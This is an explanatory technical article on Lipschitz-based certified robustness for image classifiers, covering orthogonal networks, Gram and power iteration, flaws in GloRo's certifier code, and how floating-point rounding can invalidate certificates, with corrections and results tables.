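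The kink at the origin is unavoidable because the only smooth functions with gradient norm 1 on the whole input space are linear, apart from an added constant. A network with a curved boundary can therefore have gradient norm 1 only almost everywhere, which isn't enough to make its score equal the distance to the boundary. For example, the score abs(x) + 1 has slope 1 or −1 except at x = 0, but it is always positive, so it has no boundary. Its value of 3 at x = 2 correctly certifies that no boundary lies within a distance of 3, but it can't be the distance to a boundary because none exists.

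In such a network with several classes, every pairwise score must have gradient norm 1. One solution is a last layer with perpendicular rows of length 1/√2. The difference of two rows then has length √(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, so the output margin is the certificate, with no division by √2. All earlier layers must preserve gradient lengths exactly, so none can have more outputs than inputs. The network gains channels only by rearranging each 2-by-2 block of pixels into four channels at one position.

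Brau, Rossolini and colleagues compared certificates on CIFAR-10 with the distances found by searching for the nearest boundary point. When the search ignored the limits on pixel values, the average ratio of certificate to distance was 0.96 for their network and between 0.26 and 0.52 for three other networks with K ≤ 1. A search can overestimate the distance, so the true ratios may be higher. In a separate test that kept pixel values within their permitted range, the ratio was about 0.7, because the nearest boundary point is often outside that range.

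The stricter design is somewhat less accurate. With standardised images, the network reached 72.7% accuracy and the best of the others reached 79.0%. Enlarging the images from 32 to 256 pixels on each side raised the stricter network's accuracy to 78.5% without standardisation. But radii measured on the enlarged images don't apply to the originals. If enlarging copies each pixel 64 times, every change to the original becomes 8 times as long.

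### What a small K costs

Requiring K = 1 limits how large the score can be at a given distance from the decision boundary, but it does not exclude any boundary. For two labels, the signed distance to the boundary has Lipschitz constant 1 and gives every input the same label as the original classifier.

A particular network may still be unable to compute the required function. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with GroupSort and constrained weights can approximate, as closely as desired, any function with K ≤ 1 on a bounded region. Their theorem uses the ∞-norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that the result doesn't transfer directly to Euclidean length. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved a similar result for ReLU networks that add each layer's input to its output. Both results concern a single output, and the question is still open for several outputs.

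Accuracy and robustness are also compatible if the classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, assume that any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. They define the score

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class)/(2r)

At a positive input, the distance to the positive class is zero and the distance to the negative class is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. At a negative input, the score is at most −1. Moving x by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the score changes by at most 2ε/(2r) = ε/r, and K = 1/r is a valid bound. Every input therefore has the correct label and a certificate of r.

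The theorem states the Lipschitz condition only near the data, but the proof establishes it everywhere. Multiplying the score by r gives K = 1 without changing the labels or certificates. So if the classes are separated, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust at radius r even under the global constraint. Such a classifier is hard to find because the formula requires the distance to every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a few of them.

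Yang and colleagues also compared five training methods and estimated how fast each network's outputs could change near test images. Networks with smaller estimates tended to be more accurate, with or without an attack. Penalising the gradient only at the training images did not make the estimates very small.

The number of parameters may be another cost. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider N training examples with n coordinates each and labels that contain random noise. If a model with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, they prove that, up to logarithmic factors,

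K ≥ constant × √(Nn/p)

This holds for inputs of length about 1 that are spread out in many dimensions, as on a sphere. A function with a small K takes nearly the same value almost everywhere there, so the chance that one fixed function fits all the noisy labels is about exp(−Nn/K²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so p must be at least of order Nn/K² for one of them to fit.

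Fitting N labels takes only about N parameters, but fitting them with K of order 1 takes about Nn. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so the two counts are about 50,000 and 154 million. These are not recommended network sizes, because the constants are unknown and real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The law is consistent with the result for separated classes, which shows that a suitable function exists but does not limit how many parameters are needed to represent it.

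### Why attention has no global K

Transformers use attention layers to process an input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of all tokens after a linear transformation, with weights given by a softmax of the dot products between tokens. Because the tokens affect both the values being averaged and their weights, the layer's gradient has no upper bound.

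Suppose that there are three tokens with one coordinate each, 0, s and −s, and that all trained weights are 1. The dot products of the first token with all three are zero, so each gets weight 1/3 and the output for the first token is 0. If we change the first token slightly, the output changes at the rate

1/3 + 2s²/3

This is about 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. When s = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 gives almost all the weight to the token at 100, so the output jumps from 0 to nearly 100. No finite K is valid for all s. If the tokens have bounded size, a finite K exists, but it can be very large.

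Researchers have replaced the dot product in attention with the negative squared distance between transformed tokens, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the known bound on it gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer (2023) modifies every component of the transformer, including layer normalisation, which rescales each token by its own variation and can amplify changes without limit when that variation is close to zero. Brau and colleagues report that no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt follows the general layout of recent transformer-like designs but uses shifts instead of attention.

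### Certificates compared with attacks

Fazlyab and colleagues measured certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD on the same networks, with the same norm and radius. The radius was 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | GloRo | 92.9% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| MNIST | Distance-based | 96.3% | 88.0% | 63.4% |
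| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance-based | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Distance-based | 24.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Distance-based training raised both on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it did worse than GloRo on every measure. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose by 19 points and certified accuracy by 13, so the share of images that withstood the attack but weren't certified grew from 19% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, this share fell from 11% to 8%.

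PGD may have missed adversarial examples for some of the undecided images. Others may be robust but have certificates too small to prove it. The ratios between 0.26 and 0.52 suggest that this can happen even in networks designed to have K ≤ 1.

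## Certificates under finite-precision arithmetic, 2025 to 2026

The proof of the certificate f/K applies to exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers run neural networks with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. The usual format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, so rounding can change the result of a single operation by up to about 6 parts in 100 million. Even storing a weight can introduce an error. The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is orthogonal, but 0.6 and 0.8 have no finite binary expansion. With the nearest float32 values, the matrix stretches every vector by a factor of about 1.000000024, so K ≤ 1 is no longer exactly true.

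A certificate can fail in two ways. The program may compute too small a value for K, which makes the radius too large. Or K may be correct, but the network's computed outputs differ from the real-number outputs that the theorem describes.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that rounding can invalidate certificates even for linear classifiers, where the formula for the radius is exact. They searched just inside the computed radius for perturbations that change the label, and found them for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers and for up to 15% of inputs to an MNIST neural network certified by another method. These rates apply when the perturbation's length is also computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and were lower but not zero with a guaranteed upper bound on the length. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic,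 which computes a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds them outwards. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is unreliable because the error grows with the number of coordinates and operations.

### When K is too small

Programs usually approximate the largest singular value of a layer's matrix by power iteration, the method that Tsuzuku and colleagues used. For example, suppose the matrix M doubles the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second unchanged, so its largest singular value is 2. Each step multiplies a vector v by MᵀM, and the estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. If the random starting vector is (1, 10), the next vectors are (4, 10), (16, 10) and (64, 10).

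Suppose the score is the first coordinate of Mx, minus 2. At x = (2, 0), the score is 2 and the boundary is 1 away. The table shows the radius we would certify after each step, and the results of Gram iteration, which approaches the singular value from above.

| Steps | Power iteration | Radius | Gram iteration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 1.971 | 2.236 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 1.189 | 1.682 | 2.031 | 0.985 |
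| 2 | 1.777 | 1.126 | 2.001 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 1.009 | 2.000002 | 0.999999 |

Power iteration can make a certified radius too large because it never overestimates a layer's largest singular value. That value is the maximum of ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors, so the ratio for any one vector cannot exceed it. For example, if M = diag(2, 1) and the starting vector is (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 and the certified radius is twice the true distance. Errors also multiply across layers, so if the estimate is 1% too low in each of 20 layers, the network's Lipschitz bound K is 18% too low and the radius is 22% too large. This is why Tsuzuku and colleagues added a bound on the estimate's error.

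Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, replace the matrix M with MᵀM at each step. This squares all singular values, so the largest increasingly dominates the others. They then compute the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it is never below the largest singular value. Taking one square root for each step undoes the squaring. In the example, two steps give a matrix with diagonal entries 16 and 1. Its Frobenius norm is √257, or about 16.03, and the fourth root is about 2.001.

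In exact arithmetic, stopping Gram iteration early makes the certificate smaller but still valid. Gram iteration also converges faster than power iteration. On random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, Delattre and colleagues needed fewer than 15 Gram steps to reach the limit of numerical precision, while power iteration typically needed more than 2,000. For one layer of an 18-layer residual network, a published method based on power iteration gave a bound of 2.03. Power iteration cannot exceed the true value, and running it longer gave 2.05, so the published bound was too low.

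Gram iteration stores and multiplies whole matrices. To make this practical for convolutions, Delattre and colleagues assume that image edges wrap around, but most networks pad the image with zeros. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) gives an upper bound that holds for any treatment of the edges and does not depend on the image size.

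### Flaws in GloRo's code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three ways to make the published code for GloRo issue false certificates. GloRo is the training method from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021).

The first error comes from a precaution against dividing by zero. After each step of power iteration, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. If a layer's weights are small, the length can be far below 10⁻⁹. Each rescaling then shrinks the vector, and the estimated norm comes out too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the estimate was almost 6% too low.

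To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the true bound on K essentially unchanged. GloRo's code reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58 for the modified network, so it certified at least 9,842 of the 10,000 test images. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at least 86.8% of the certificates were false and the network's true robust accuracy is at most 13.2%.

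The second flaw is that the code mishandles ties. When it searches for the strongest rival, it excludes every class with the same output as the predicted class, instead of excluding only the predicted class. If all outputs are equal, no rival remains and the code certifies the input at every radius, even though the input lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues did so for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

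The third flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic itself. For a tiny network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed K = 0 and certified everything.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks whether code meets its specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, no input within ε of the original can get a different label. The proof covers the code as well as the formula, but it assumes some standard facts about norms.

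The program uses the layer product to bound K separately for each pair of classes. It does all calculations in exact fractions. To keep the fractions from growing too long, it truncates numbers to 16 decimal places during Gram iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error.

The table compares certified robust accuracy according to GloRo's code and the verified certifier, for networks trained with GloRo in the normal way.

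| Dataset | Radius | GloRo's code | Verified certifier | Time to bound K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.41% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.57% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.17% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

For these ordinary networks, the two programs differ by at most 0.22 percentage points. Certificates issued only by GloRo's code may still be valid, because the verified bound on K is slightly larger than necessary. The flaws matter mainly if someone chooses the weights or inputs to exploit them, for example by publishing a network that others certify with GloRo's code. Tobler and colleagues consider that code adequate for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

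The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its specification also assumes that the network computes its outputs in real arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding errors in those outputs.

### When the outputs are rounded

Neighbouring float32 numbers between 67 million and 134 million are 8 apart. Suppose a network computes its score by adding 100 million to x, subtracting 100 million, and then subtracting 2. In real arithmetic the score is x − 2, with K = 1 and a boundary at x = 2. In float32, the first sum rounds to 100,000,000 for x between 0 and 4, and to 100,000,008 for x just above 4. The computed score is therefore −2 up to x = 4 and then jumps to 6.

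At x = 5, the real score of 3 would certify a radius of 3, and the computed score of 6 would certify a radius of 6. But the computed network's decision boundary is only 1 away. Increasing K does not solve this problem, because the computed score changes by 8 over an arbitrarily short distance and so has no useful Lipschitz constant.

In most networks, rounding errors are far smaller and the bound on K is larger than necessary, which might be enough to keep the certificates valid. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this with the verified certifier on the three networks in the table above. He looked for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary where the certifier wrongly guarantees that the label stays the same. Starting from a test image, he crossed the boundary with DeepFool, then searched back along the line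 by bisection.

He stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network, and confirmed each pair in exact arithmetic. The certificates are thus not strictly valid, but the false ones had radii of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The smallest radius in the table above, 0.141, is about 70,000 times the largest false one. The radii of the false certificates depend on the number format. They reached about 0.009 with float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ with float64, which keeps 53.

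Murray also attacked every certified test image at the radii in the table, allowing only images whose pixel values are multiples of 1/255. He found no false certificates. The attack can miss some, but the result suggests that rounding has no practical effect on these three networks when they run in float32.

### When an adversary chooses the weights

An adversary can leave K unchanged and still make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled its effect with biases in the output layer. In real arithmetic the outputs stay almost the same, and biases don't affect the gradient bound. In float32, adding large numbers and subtracting them again leaves large rounding errors, as in the example with 100 million. The network's rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude.

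The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 images at radius 0.3. The table shows how many false certificates Murray found on test images at the standard radii.

| Network | Added bias | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
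| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums. The accuracy of the other two networks also stayed within 2 percentage points of its original value, so checking accuracy and K would not reveal the change.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray's correction keeps the real-arithmetic K and adds a separate bound on rounding. Let E(r) be an upper bound on the difference between the computed score and the real score at every input within distance r of x. Take any input x′ within ε of x. Its computed score is at least its real score minus E(ε). That real score is at least the real score at x minus Kε, which in turn is at least the computed score at x minus E(0) minus Kε. The label is therefore safe within ε if, for every rival class,

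computed score at x > Kε + E(0) + E(ε)

In the example with 100 million, rounding to a multiple of 8 changes the score by up to 4. The right-hand side is then at least 8, while the computed score at x = 5 is 6, so this condition correctly gives no certificate.

Murray bounds a network's errors layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by roughly its norm, and it adds rounding errors of its own. If a unit sums n products, the rounding error in float32 is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.02% of that sum. In float16 it is more than 100%, which makes the bound useless. The method also checks that no number in the calculation can exceed the format's largest value.

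These worst-case bounds can be far larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, an engineer can run the network in float64 and measure how much the float32 values differ at x. Adding the float64 run's tiny worst-case error to this difference gives a valid and usually much smaller bound. The engineer can also use the sizes of the values inside the network during the float64 run to tighten the bound for the ball around x.

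### What the correction costs

The corrected method rejected all the false certificates Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the standard radii for the networks with added biases. For ordinary float32 networks, it gave the following certified robust accuracy. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements.

| Dataset | Real arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | With float64 measurements |
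|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

On CIFAR-10, the share of all test images with a certificate, including misclassified ones, fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. With measurements, the share rose to 32.95%. Murray's attack on the same network found no false certificates at this radius, so the lost certificates may have been true.

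The large effect of rounding on CIFAR-10 depends more on the length of the input relative to the certified radius than on network size. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the calculation, while the lead needed in real arithmetic, Kε, grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the allowance for rounding was 1.09 times Kε on CIFAR-10 but only 0.08 times Kε on EMNIST, even though the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

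On all of these networks, the corrected method certifies the same images with float64 execution as in real arithmetic. With float16, it certifies no images.

The correction also needs a bound on K that rounding cannot make too small. Murray runs Gram iteration in float64, bounds the rounding error of each step and adds it to the result. For the CIFAR-10 network this takes 19.5 seconds, and each layer's bound agrees with the exact-fraction result to within 4 parts in 100 billion. Certifying an image then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds.

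For comparison, Murray used ERAN, a verifier that tracks bounds on every unit and accounts for rounding. His float32 adaptation counts less rounding error than a valid certificate requires, and it only had to cover a smaller set of changes contained in the Euclidean ball. Even so, its certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00%. On MNIST, it certified slightly more images than Murray's method.

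Murray checked his theorems with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The experiments cover only fully connected ReLU networks, all far smaller than the largest LipNeXt. The proofs assume that every operation follows the standard rounding rules, so they do not yet cover hardware that merges several operations into one or uses lower precision internally.
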